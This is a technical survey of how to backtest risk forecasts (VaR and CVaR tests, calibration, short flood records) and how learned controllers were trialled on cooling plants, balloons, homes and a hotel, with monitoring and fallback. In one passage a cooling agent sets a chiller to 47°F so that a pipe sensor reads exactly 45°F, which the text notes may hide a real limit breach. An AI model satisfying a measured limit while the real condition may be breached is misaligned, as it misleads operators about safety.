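The threshold of 3.84 is unreliable when breaches are rare. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1999) simulated 250 daily forecasts at α = 1% and found that this threshold rejects accurate forecasts 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. Most of these false alarms come from records with no breaches, which occur 8% of the time and have a statistic of 5.03. Calculating the exact probabilities is safer when so few breaches are expected.

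The test also misses many bad forecasts. Under the banking rules that Lopez describes, a model with up to four breaches in 250 days counts as acceptable, and one with ten or more counts as inaccurate. A bank whose true breach rate is 2%, double the permitted rate, still has a 44% chance of recording four or fewer breaches.

### Breaches that come in runs

A forecast can have the right number of breaches and still fail when it matters, because it takes no account of a drought or heat wave already under way. Christoffersen's test, from 1998, checks whether a breach is more likely just after another breach. Let n₀₁ be the number of times a breach followed a period without one, n₁₁ the number of times a breach followed a breach, and so on. The test compares the likelihood of the record under two separate breach rates, π₀ and π₁, with its likelihood under a single rate π:

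L₁ = (1 − π₀)^n₀₀ π₀^n₀₁ (1 − π₁)^n₁₀ π₁^n₁₁

L₀ = (1 − π)^(n₀₀+n₁₀) π^(n₀₁+n₁₁)

LR_ind = 2 (ln L₁ − ln L₀)

Adding LR_ind to Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test, with a large-sample threshold of 5.99.

Suppose an agent predicts a 5% chance of water shortage every year, and shortages occur in five of 100 years. Kupiec's statistic is zero because the observed frequency matches the prediction. If the five years are far apart, LR_ind is 0.5. If they form one drought of three years and another of two, LR_ind is 13.5, and the analyst rejects the forecast. The agent needs recent inflow in its state so that its prediction can rise once a drought has begun.

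The test compares only neighbouring periods, so it can miss longer patterns. Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, report that practitioners usually prefer to plot the breaches and look for clusters.

Predicted returns over long periods are also hard to test because the periods overlap. If an agent predicts its total for the next ten years every year, consecutive totals share nine years of weather. A single bad year can then cause ten breaches in a row, even if every forecast was right. Fifty years of records contain only five ten-year totals that do not overlap.

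### Scoring forecasts against each other

Lopez proposed scoring forecasts by both the number of breaches and their squared size. But a score that penalizes only breaches is lowest for a forecast so cautious that no outcome ever breaches it, so a good score must also penalize needless caution. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some score is lowest, on average, only for the true value.

A quantile is elicitable. For a forecast v and an outcome x, one suitable score is

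(1[x ≤ v] − α)(v − x)

where the bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 otherwise. In the original reservoir example, the VaR of holding at α = 10% is 100. A forecast of 100 has an average score of 22.5, while a forecast of 0 scores 27.5 and a very cautious forecast of −400 scores 47.5.

CVaR alone has no such score. Suppose plan A always earns 0, while plan B loses 100 with probability 25% and earns 100 otherwise. At α = 50%, both have a CVaR of 0. If a coin toss decides between them, the CVaR of the result is −25. If a score's average were lowest at a forecast of 0 for both A and B, it would also be lowest at 0 for the coin toss, because the average score for the coin toss is the mean of the averages for A and B. The score would therefore favor a forecast of 0 over the correct forecast of −25.

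The two plans have different VaRs, 0 for A and 100 for B, which is why a joint score can work. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of such scores. With v for the VaR forecast and c for the CVaR forecast, one member is

(1[x ≤ v] − α)(v − x) + e^c [c − v + max(v − x, 0)/α − 1]

The first part is the quantile score. The second part is lowest when c equals the average of v − max(v − x, 0)/α, the quantity in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Returns need rescaling before scoring because e^c becomes enormous if c is in the hundreds.

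Acerbi and Szekely argue that CVaR can be backtested even though it is not elicitable, because elicitability helps to choose between models but is unnecessary for testing one. Some people had concluded otherwise when CVaR was found not to be elicitable. Fissler and colleagues agree that testing doesn't require elicitability, but argue that regulators should compare models too. In their simulations, traditional tests on 250 outcomes accepted a simplistic forecast even though a more informative one was available, because such tests can only check whether a forecast is right given the information it uses.

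They also consider who should bear the burden of proof. A regulator could accept a new model unless it scores significantly worse than the standard one, or accept it only if it scores significantly better. The second requirement is safer for an agent that would replace a dam's established release rule, but even a better model may fail it if the record is short.

### Testing CVaR directly

Acerbi and Szekely's tests compare the losses in breach periods with the predicted CVaR. If L is the loss, C the predicted CVaR of the loss and T the number of periods, their first two statistics are

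Z₁ = 1 − (average of L/C over the breaches)

Z₂ = 1 − (sum of L/C over the breaches)/(Tα)

Both average zero if the forecast is right and become negative if it understates the risk. Suppose an agent predicts a CVaR of 400 at α = 2.5% on each of 250 days, so we expect 6.25 breaches.

| Breaches | Average loss on those days | Z₁ | Z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 400 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 600 | −0.5 | −0.44 |
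| 10 | 400 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 500 | −0.25 | −1.0 |

Z₁ measures only the size of the breaches, so it suits an agent whose VaR has already passed a count test. Z₂ measures both their size and their number. Acerbi and Szekely found that, for 250 periods and this α, when the forecast is right Z₂ falls below about −0.7 in 5% of cases and below −1.8 in 0.01%. Only the last row would therefore fail. These thresholds hardly depend on the shape of the distribution unless its tail is very heavy. For the heaviest tail they tried, the second threshold moved from −1.8 to −4.4, so an analyst testing forecasts of flood damage, which can have a very heavy tail, should find the threshold by simulation.

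When true losses were 22% larger than predicted, Z₂ detected the error in 52% of simulations and the banking count test in 37%. When the tail was far heavier than predicted but the overall variance was unchanged, Z₂ detected the error in only 12% of simulations. A third test, which uses each outcome's rank within its whole predicted distribution, detected it in 49%.

Z₂ also depends on the VaR forecast, because VaR determines which periods count as breaches. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) explains that a badly calibrated VaR can therefore make the test reject a good CVaR forecast or accept a bad one. Acerbi and Szekely later proposed tests that are only slightly sensitive to VaR. Another approach is to count breaches of several tail quantiles together. Kratz, Lok and McNeil, in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, found that this requires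 at least four quantiles. This approach suits agents that learn quantiles, because they already store the necessary forecasts.

### Tests that can be read at any time

An analyst who repeats an ordinary test at the 5% level every year and stops at the first rejection will reject correct forecasts far more than 5% of the time. Waiting until a fixed date to test avoids this problem, but is unsuitable for a dam that may already be dangerous.

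Sequential tests allow the analyst to look after every outcome. They track a number that behaves like the capital of a gambler betting against the forecast. It starts at 1, and after each period the analyst multiplies it by

1 − λ + λE

where λ is the share of capital at stake, chosen before the outcome, and E is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the forecast is right. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, explain the inequality that makes this work: if the forecast is right, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore reject the forecast as soon as it does.

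To test a claim that floods occur in at most 1% of years, let E be 100 in a flood year and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.04, a flood multiplies the capital by 4.96 and a year without one multiplies it by 0.96. Two floods in the first few years would raise the capital above 20. But if the true chance is 5%, reaching 20 takes more than 72 years on average, even though this λ is close to the best choice for that case. Continuous monitoring can end the test sooner if floods cluster early, but the test can still require decades of data.

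For CVaR, the statistic is

E = max(L − v, 0)/(α(C − v))

where v is the predicted VaR of the loss. This compares the loss beyond VaR with the average that the forecast implies. It requires the true VaR. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, show that an estimated VaR can push the average of E above 1 even when the CVaR forecast is right, which breaks the guarantee against false alarms. Their alternative calculates the capital for many candidate VaRs and uses the lowest. For changing conditions, it assumes a particular time-series model of how VaR moves, one designed for financial data. Nobody should assume that the same model fits a river.

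These tests detect only understated risk. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that a bank can pass by deliberately overstating its risk and holding more capital. An agent that predicts disaster every year would pass too, so designers also need a score that penalizes excess caution.

### Checking predicted probabilities

A safety critic predicts a different probability in each situation, so one overall count of harmful outcomes is not enough to test its predictions. A reliability diagram groups similar predictions and plots the average prediction in each group against how often harm followed. If harm follows 10% of the predictions near 10%, and 30% of those near 30%, the points lie on the diagonal.

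The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. In the snow-survey example, one agent predicts the overall flood chance of 5% every winter, while another reads the survey and predicts 1% after little snow and 21% after deep snow. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.0411, compared with 0.0475) because it can tell dangerous winters from safe ones.

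The Brier score is much less useful for rare harm. If the true risk is always 1%, a correct forecast scores 0.0099 on average and a forecast of zero scores 0.0100. A designer who compares critics by this score could easily pick one that always predicts zero risk.

A low Brier score is also evidence of accuracy only for the situations in the data. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), on language-model agents, relates the Brier score to the error in predicted success, but the result extends to a choice between actions only if the data include what follows each candidate action. A shield removes some of these data. For example, if it blocks every action with a predicted risk above 10%, the data won't include the outcomes of those actions, so those predictions can't be checked.

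### What audits of learned predictions have found

In a simulator, an analyst can restart from the same state thousands of times and compare the agent's predicted distribution of returns with the actual returns. Prasad did this for 33 agents on three small video games in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026). The agents used QR-DQN, IQN or C51, a related method that assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of returns. Prasad looked for states where an agent predicted a trade-off between its two best actions, with neither safer at every quantile, and simulated each action 2,000 times.

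Depending on the game and method, the simulations refuted 40–95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs and confirmed almost none. Some of these predictions came from states where the game was already lost and every simulation gave the same return. Randomly shuffling the predictions among the states left the share refuted about the same. For QR-DQN, it was 81% with shuffling and 79% without.

The audit could detect real risk. In a test environment where each step offered a sure reward or a fair gamble with the same mean, it confirmed 97% of the audited states as real trade-offs, and the predicted and true sizes correlated at 0.92. The three games probably contained few real trade-offs, so their results mainly show that agents can predict risk where there is none. They are weaker evidence about environments where risk is large and easy to observe.

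Prasad also checked whether the predictions led to safer choices. The next table covers QR-DQN at α = 10% in states with strong predicted trade-offs and a clear true difference in CVaR.

| Game | Safer action chosen by predicted CVaR | Safer action chosen by predicted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% |

Each row is based on only 27 to 35 states. The differences are large in Breakout and Seaquest, but in Asterix the predicted CVaR did no better than chance. In Seaquest, ignoring the predicted risk would have been safer than using it. Training agents to maximise CVaR did not correct the predictions, and averaging five networks only partly did. Recalibration shrank the false claims, but the corrected predictions then identified none of the real trade-offs.

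Prasad's earlier audits contained two mistakes that anyone testing with a simulator could repeat. In the first, every restart copied the random-number generator, so all the simulations of an action were identical and all predicted risk looked false. In the second, 200 simulations per action were too few, and noise made two thirds of the predictions appear confirmed.

*Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five methods on one risk task, with six training runs each. C51 and IQN had tail errors of 1.3 and 5.3 and found the best policy in every run, while another method had an error of about 48 and never found it. An agent can therefore choose well with a somewhat inaccurate estimate of the tail, at least on a simple task, but that estimate would still be wrong for a regulator who needs the CVaR itself.

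Safety critics can also rank states well without giving reliable probabilities. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), the 10% of states that a walking robot's critic rated most dangerous had 6.88 times the overall collision rate. This ranking helps in deciding where to be careful, but it doesn't show that the predicted risks are accurate, because doubling them all would leave the ranking unchanged. A shield that blocks actions above a 5% risk needs accurate risk estimates. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that earlier critics were not explicitly calibrated to the true chance of staying safe, and could be inconsistent or too cautious.

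Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key reason why agents break their limits during training. High overall accuracy may hide this error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), one learned cost model classified outcomes accurately but missed the heavy tail of the cost distribution, so its predicted average cost was below the limit while the true average was above it.

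Designers can correct a critic with held-out data. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) found that predicted probabilities of safety above 50% tended to be overconfident in simulated driving and balancing tasks, and that recalibration consistently reduced the error. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) instead adjusted the threshold at which a robot pouring rice switches to a fallback controller. The target was to miss at most 12% of spills. A controller that relied on camera images had to switch at a predicted failure probability of only 2%, while one trained with more kinds of sensor data could wait until 24%. Both came close to the target. This correction needs examples of failure, which are easier to collect when failures do little harm, as with spilled rice.

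*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes how interventions can rescue language-model agents from failure but also disrupt runs that would have succeeded, so an accurate warning does not guarantee a better outcome.

### How many flood-free years are enough

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that floods occur in at most 1% of years. If the true chance were 1% a year, the probability of n years without a flood would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The regulator therefore needs a record of 299 flood-free years, or 473 years if the record includes one flood. An agent with a 0.5% annual chance of flooding, half the permitted limit, would have only a 22% chance of going 299 years without a flood.

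Short records provide little evidence about whether a predicted risk is accurate. A reservoir with a 5% yearly flood risk has a 36% chance of going 20 years without a flood. After 20 flood-free years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly flood chance is still about 14%. All the tests above have this problem because they depend on observed outcomes.

A simulator can generate 299 years of data in minutes, but it may produce floods at the wrong rate, so analysts look for more information about the real river.

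### Making more of a short record

Pooling sites is the most direct approach. Thirty reservoirs observed for ten years provide 300 reservoir-years, but these are not independent because one storm can flood a whole region. If flood years at any two reservoirs have a correlation of 0.2, the pooled record is worth about 44 independent years for estimating the average risk. An average can also hide a dangerous site. If 29 reservoirs have an annual flood risk of 0.7% and one has a risk of 10%, the average is still about 1%.

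Near misses are more common than floods, so records contain more of them. Suppose the water comes within a metre of the crest in 10% of years, and one in ten of these near misses becomes a flood. Fifty years of records would then contain about five near misses. But showing with 95% confidence that at most a tenth of near misses become floods takes 29 near misses without a flood, or about 290 years of records, nearly as many as testing the flood frequency directly. Using near misses therefore saves time only if the fraction that become floods can be estimated from physics or from other sites. A new policy may also change this fraction. For example, an agent that keeps the water just below the crest will have many near misses, and the fraction that become floods may differ from that in the operators' records.

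Extreme-value models use the sizes of moderately large events to estimate the chance of larger ones. A common model, the generalised Pareto distribution, describes how far levels rise above a high threshold u:

P(level > u + y | level > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Suppose the river exceeds 5 metres in 10% of years, σ is 0.5 metres and the dam overtops at 6.5 metres.

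| Tail shape ξ | Yearly chance of overtopping |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.95% |

The answer varies almost tenfold, and the record gives little basis for choosing among the values. Even with 50 years above the threshold, which would take about 500 years to collect, a 95% interval for ξ centred on zero would run from roughly −0.28 to 0.28. A lower threshold gives more data, but the formula may not fit those smaller events. *The Uncertain Shape of Grey Swans* (2020) treats the threshold as uncertain for this reason. Analysts can check the extrapolation in finance, because daily prices supply about 250 outcomes a year, compared with one for annual floods. *GARCH-UGH* (2021) does this by applying Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests to extreme-value forecasts of market losses.

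The model also assumes that the same process produces moderate and extreme water levels. An agent can break this assumption by opening a spillway at 6 metres. It is better to fit the model to river inflows, which the agent does not control, then generate extreme inflows and run the policy on them.

Tree rings and lake sediments can extend some climate records by centuries. A 500-year reconstruction would contain about five events of a kind that has a 1% chance of happening each year. Tree rings are better suited to studying droughts than floods, because annual growth depends more on a season's moisture than on a single day's flood peak. Using them assumes that the relation between growth and river flow has stayed the same, and that past centuries are a guide to the present climate. If the yearly chance of a flood stayed at 1% for 450 years and then rose steadily to 3% over the next 50, the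 500-year average would be 1.1%, little more than a third of the current risk.

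## Trials of learned controllers on physical systems

A trial on real equipment can expose faults that replays and simulators leave out, such as a drifting sensor or a command that never arrives. Such trials are uncommon, and the best-documented ones are mostly of heating and cooling in buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, cites Wang and Hong's earlier finding that only 11% of the studies they reviewed on reinforcement learning for building control had tested a controller in a real building.

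### Cooling two commercial sites

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, to test an agent on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent chose 12 settings for the cooling plant, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

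The researchers kept the limits out of the reward because they found it very hard to put a price on breaking them. There were 59 limits on the settings themselves, which a program could guarantee, and 24 on later sensor readings, which it could only predict. At each step, the agent did the following:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the 59 limits.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 readings for each combination.
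3. It discarded any combination whose predicted readings broke a limit, after adding a margin that grew with the disagreement among the networks.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a margin for disagreement. In 5% of steps, it tried a promising but less certain one.

This is an action filter, so it protects the plant only if the predictions are right. At first, the networks ignored many of the settings because the old controller had rarely varied them, and the networks could predict its data well without learning what those settings did. Ordinary measures of prediction error did not reveal the problem. The researchers found it by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions moved as engineers expected. They later trained the networks only on data collected while the agent was in control, although they had about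 ten times as much from the old controller.

The agent and Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved least in hot weather with high loads, when the equipment was close to full capacity and had little spare capacity to correct a mistake.

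The agent kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. But some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the researchers worked with Trane to change them. The number of breaches therefore depends partly on where people set the limits.

Whether a controller keeps within a safety limit also depends on the sensors. In one case, the water in the main supply pipe was not supposed to exceed 45°F, but the pipe's sensor read 2°F lower than the sensor inside a chiller. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave a reading of exactly 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor. But if the pipe's sensor was the faulty one, the water was too warm and the records would not show the breach.

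Rawat counts this work as two live experiments rather than a lasting, widespread deployment. Rawat also does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one Google used.

### Balloons in the stratosphere

Loon, a company that provided internet access from high-altitude balloons, put a learned controller into regular service. A balloon could only rise or sink, so the controller had to find winds that would keep the balloon near its target. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) explain that forecast errors and sparse wind measurements complicate this task. The controller learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours.

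*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) is Loon's own account of two balloon trials. In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with the learned controller over Peru, near another with its conventional controller. The learned controller stayed closer to the target, and neither balloon needed human intervention. Loon then flew several balloons for 39 days, or nearly 3,000 flight hours, over a part of the Pacific where the conventional controller was known to do very well. The learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of the target more often and used less power. Loon then adopted it for normal operations, but the company closed in 2021.

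The 50 km radius was a performance target, and a balloon that left it could often return. Safety depended on a separate layer around the neural network. Candido does not report how often that layer intervened or whether a balloon broke a safety limit. Even 3,000 hours without a serious failure would rule out only failure rates above about one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a balloon would have about seven failures on a 312-day flight, Loon's longest.

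### Homes and hotels since 2025

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a reinforcement learning agent in an occupied house in Indiana for a month in early 2025 (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*). They knew of only 43 days of earlier residential trials in the peer-reviewed literature. The agent chose a thermostat setting each hour, and a fixed rule blocked any setting below 17°C. It started by imitating the existing controller, then updated its model of the house daily.

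The comparison was weaker than in the cooling trials because the other controllers had run in the house two winters earlier. One of them was model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the house. The researchers adjusted for the weather once by outdoor temperature alone and once by the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. With the second adjustment, a controller does not score better simply by keeping the house colder.

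| Measure | Constant setting | Model predictive control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for temperature difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Predicted share of people uncomfortable | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

More than half of the learned controller's apparent saving seems to have come from the house being colder. The 95% interval for the 20.9% figure is wide, from 2.6% to 38.3%. The difference between the two advanced controllers was not significant under either method.

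The occupants reported discomfort three times. In the last two cases, the temperature setting and the indoor temperature were both 18°C, which matched the occupants' own schedule for that time and was above the 17°C minimum. The researchers set that minimum to keep the house from becoming dangerously cold and relied on the agent's reward to account for comfort, so staying above the minimum did not guarantee comfort.

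Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained an agent in a detailed simulation of a real home. They then let it control that home for part of a heating season without further training. The agent adjusted the heating valves and the temperature of the water from the heat pump. The researchers report that it kept indoor temperatures within the comfort limits. Five of the seven researchers work for Georg Fischer Building Flow Solutions, and the controller is commercial, so an independent trial would be useful.

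*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that recommends valve positions for 104 cooling units in a hotel but does not yet control them. It has done this since 19 September 2026, while the existing system continues to run the units. If the agent took control, a fixed rule would limit each change to 10 percentage points per five-minute step. The trial has already exposed problems. For one type of room unit that was missing from the agent's training, its recommendations swing between extreme valve positions. The fans in room units are also off 23% of the time, although the training records showed them always on.

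The energy meter needs repair, so nobody can estimate savings yet. Ali and colleagues have built a model of how much energy a building would use under its existing controls, and tested it at a second hotel. Its total was within 0.07% of actual use over one 46-day period, but off by nearly 8% over another 43-day period, after energy use had changed. That error is almost as large as the saving at the first cooling site. They plan to alternate controllers daily in a later trial, which would make the comparison less dependent on this model.

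Work on water systems offers less field evidence. *Mimir* (2026) compares irrigation agents based on language models with recorded irrigation decisions in a common evaluation program, but does not treat this as a comparison with actual harvests. It also warns against judging a controller by water use alone, because one that never irrigates would use the least. The pump-control task from Salaorni and colleagues uses realistic demand data but a simulated water network.

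### From past records to full control

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) proposes an order for gathering evidence about a learned policy. Researchers first check whether the problem and the data make sense, then make estimates from past records and run stress tests, and finally conduct prospective studies and monitor the policy after launch. Each step depends on the earlier ones but does not replace them. For physical systems, the later steps can be divided by how much control the agent has.

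| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss about rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from past records | Whether the policy looks promising under stated assumptions | Harm that is absent from the records or has unrecorded causes |
| Silent running beside the operator | Faulty data and strange recommendations in live conditions | What would have happened if someone had followed them |
| Advice to a human | Which recommendations operators reject, and why | Harm that the operators prevented |
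| Limited control | Real effects within a restricted range | Harm outside that range or after the trial |
| Full control | Real effects, including states that the policy itself creates | Any harm too rare to occur during the trial |

The heat-alert agents have reached only the first stage, and the hotel agent has reached the second. The agent in the cooling trials had limited control, while Loon's controller eventually ran balloons in normal service.

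During silent running, the agent sees only the states that the operators create. If dam operators keep a reservoir low, an agent may recommend holding water every week without encountering the full reservoir that its advice would produce. Analysts can partly fix this by feeding live inflow data into a simulated reservoir that follows the agent's recommendations.

When an agent only advises operators, a different problem arises because the results depend on both. Suppose an agent always recommends holding water, which would cause floods in 5% of years if operators always complied. The operators recognise four out of five flood years in advance and draw down the reservoir in those years, but otherwise follow the advice. The town then floods in only 1% of years, which makes the agent look five times safer than it is. Analysts therefore need to record every rejected recommendation and the river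 flow that followed. Operators can also trust a system too much. Zhao warns that this tendency, called automation bias, can cause harm even when a model is accurate.

Trials with limited control can measure average effects much faster than rare harm. Ali and colleagues calculate that measuring a 10% energy saving to within half its size, with 68% confidence, would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving about four months. By contrast, distinguishing a 5% yearly flood risk from a 1% risk would take roughly 280 years under each controller, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

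Alternating controllers daily to compare them would not work for a dam. Water held on Monday raises Tuesday's level, so a flood on Tuesday might result from Monday's control decisions. Luo and colleagues could handle this carryover by discarding two hours of data because a cooling plant adjusts within hours. For reservoirs, assigning whole seasons or separate reservoirs to each controller would be better, but this leaves far fewer comparisons.

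### Why sea walls and fisheries can seldom go further

Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require. A sea wall takes years to build, lasts for decades and may not face a severe storm for a generation. Planners can compare an agent's recommendation with their own today, but they may not learn which was better until after 2050. Building a short section first would test the construction costs, but would show little about how well the wall protects against rare storms.

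Fishery managers can set a new quota every year, but they usually have no second, identical stock for comparison. Silent running, in which the agent's quotas are recorded but not used, can show whether the agent would set lower quotas than the managers, but not how the stock would respond. Giving the agent control would show the response, but a quota that pushes the stock below a tipping point could destroy the fishery. Managers could limit the trial to small changes in quota, although these would reveal little about the stocks closest to collapse.

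Heat alerts are better suited to field trials because forecasters make decisions daily in many counties and can change their approach the next day. Zhao describes micro-randomised trials, which repeatedly randomise small decisions, such as whether to send a health message. Forecasters could randomise alerts on borderline days, while always issuing them in dangerous heat. Such a trial could measure whether alerts reduce hospital admissions, but only in borderline conditions.

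### Monitoring and fallback

A controller that passes a trial can still fail later, so operators need to monitor its inputs and commands as well as the results. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose readings were stuck, jumped suddenly or were in different units from the limits. In the Indiana house, communication and measurement failures interrupted the agent five times, with about seven days lost in total. Mulayim and colleagues point out that lost commands are especially harmful to an agent that keeps learning. If the log records a command that never reached the thermostat, the agent learns a false link between its action and the temperature. They recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data.

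Zhao's monitoring list also includes the mix of actions, results for different groups, uncertainty and human overrides. A sudden change in any of them should lead to a review, a return to an earlier version or a new trial. For a dam, operators could also track how often the water comes near a limit and how often the fallback takes over, since a year without a flood is less reassuring if the fallback often had to prevent one.

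An agent that keeps learning after deployment also needs repeated checks. Luo and colleagues retrained their agent every day. Ali and colleagues plan to let theirs learn each night, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy. A program scores each new version on days left out of training, and engineers can restore the previous version by copying a file.

At the cooling plants, an operator had to switch the agent on, and Trane or the researchers could turn it off at any time. Control also returned automatically to the old rules if the agent broke a limit by more than a set amount or found no settings that met all the limits. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to switch the agent back on by hand.

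Waiting until the agent violates a limit may be acceptable when the result is slightly warm water, but at a dam that is too late. If a flood can raise a reservoir by 0.4 metres an hour and operators need three hours to notice an alarm and open the gates, the agent must hand over control at least 1.2 metres below the crest. Even that works only if the open gates can stop the rise. The hotel system's planned threshold is much looser, since a cooling unit would lose its learned controller only when the measured rate of violations reached 60%.

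Limits on how fast a controller can change a setting also affect the fallback. The hotel rule of 10 percentage points per step reduces the harm from one bad command, but a closed valve then needs about 50 minutes to open fully. A fallback subject to the same rule has to take over early enough to allow for this delay. The fallback also needs a separate sensor if a faulty reading might trigger the handover, since otherwise it will act on the same error.
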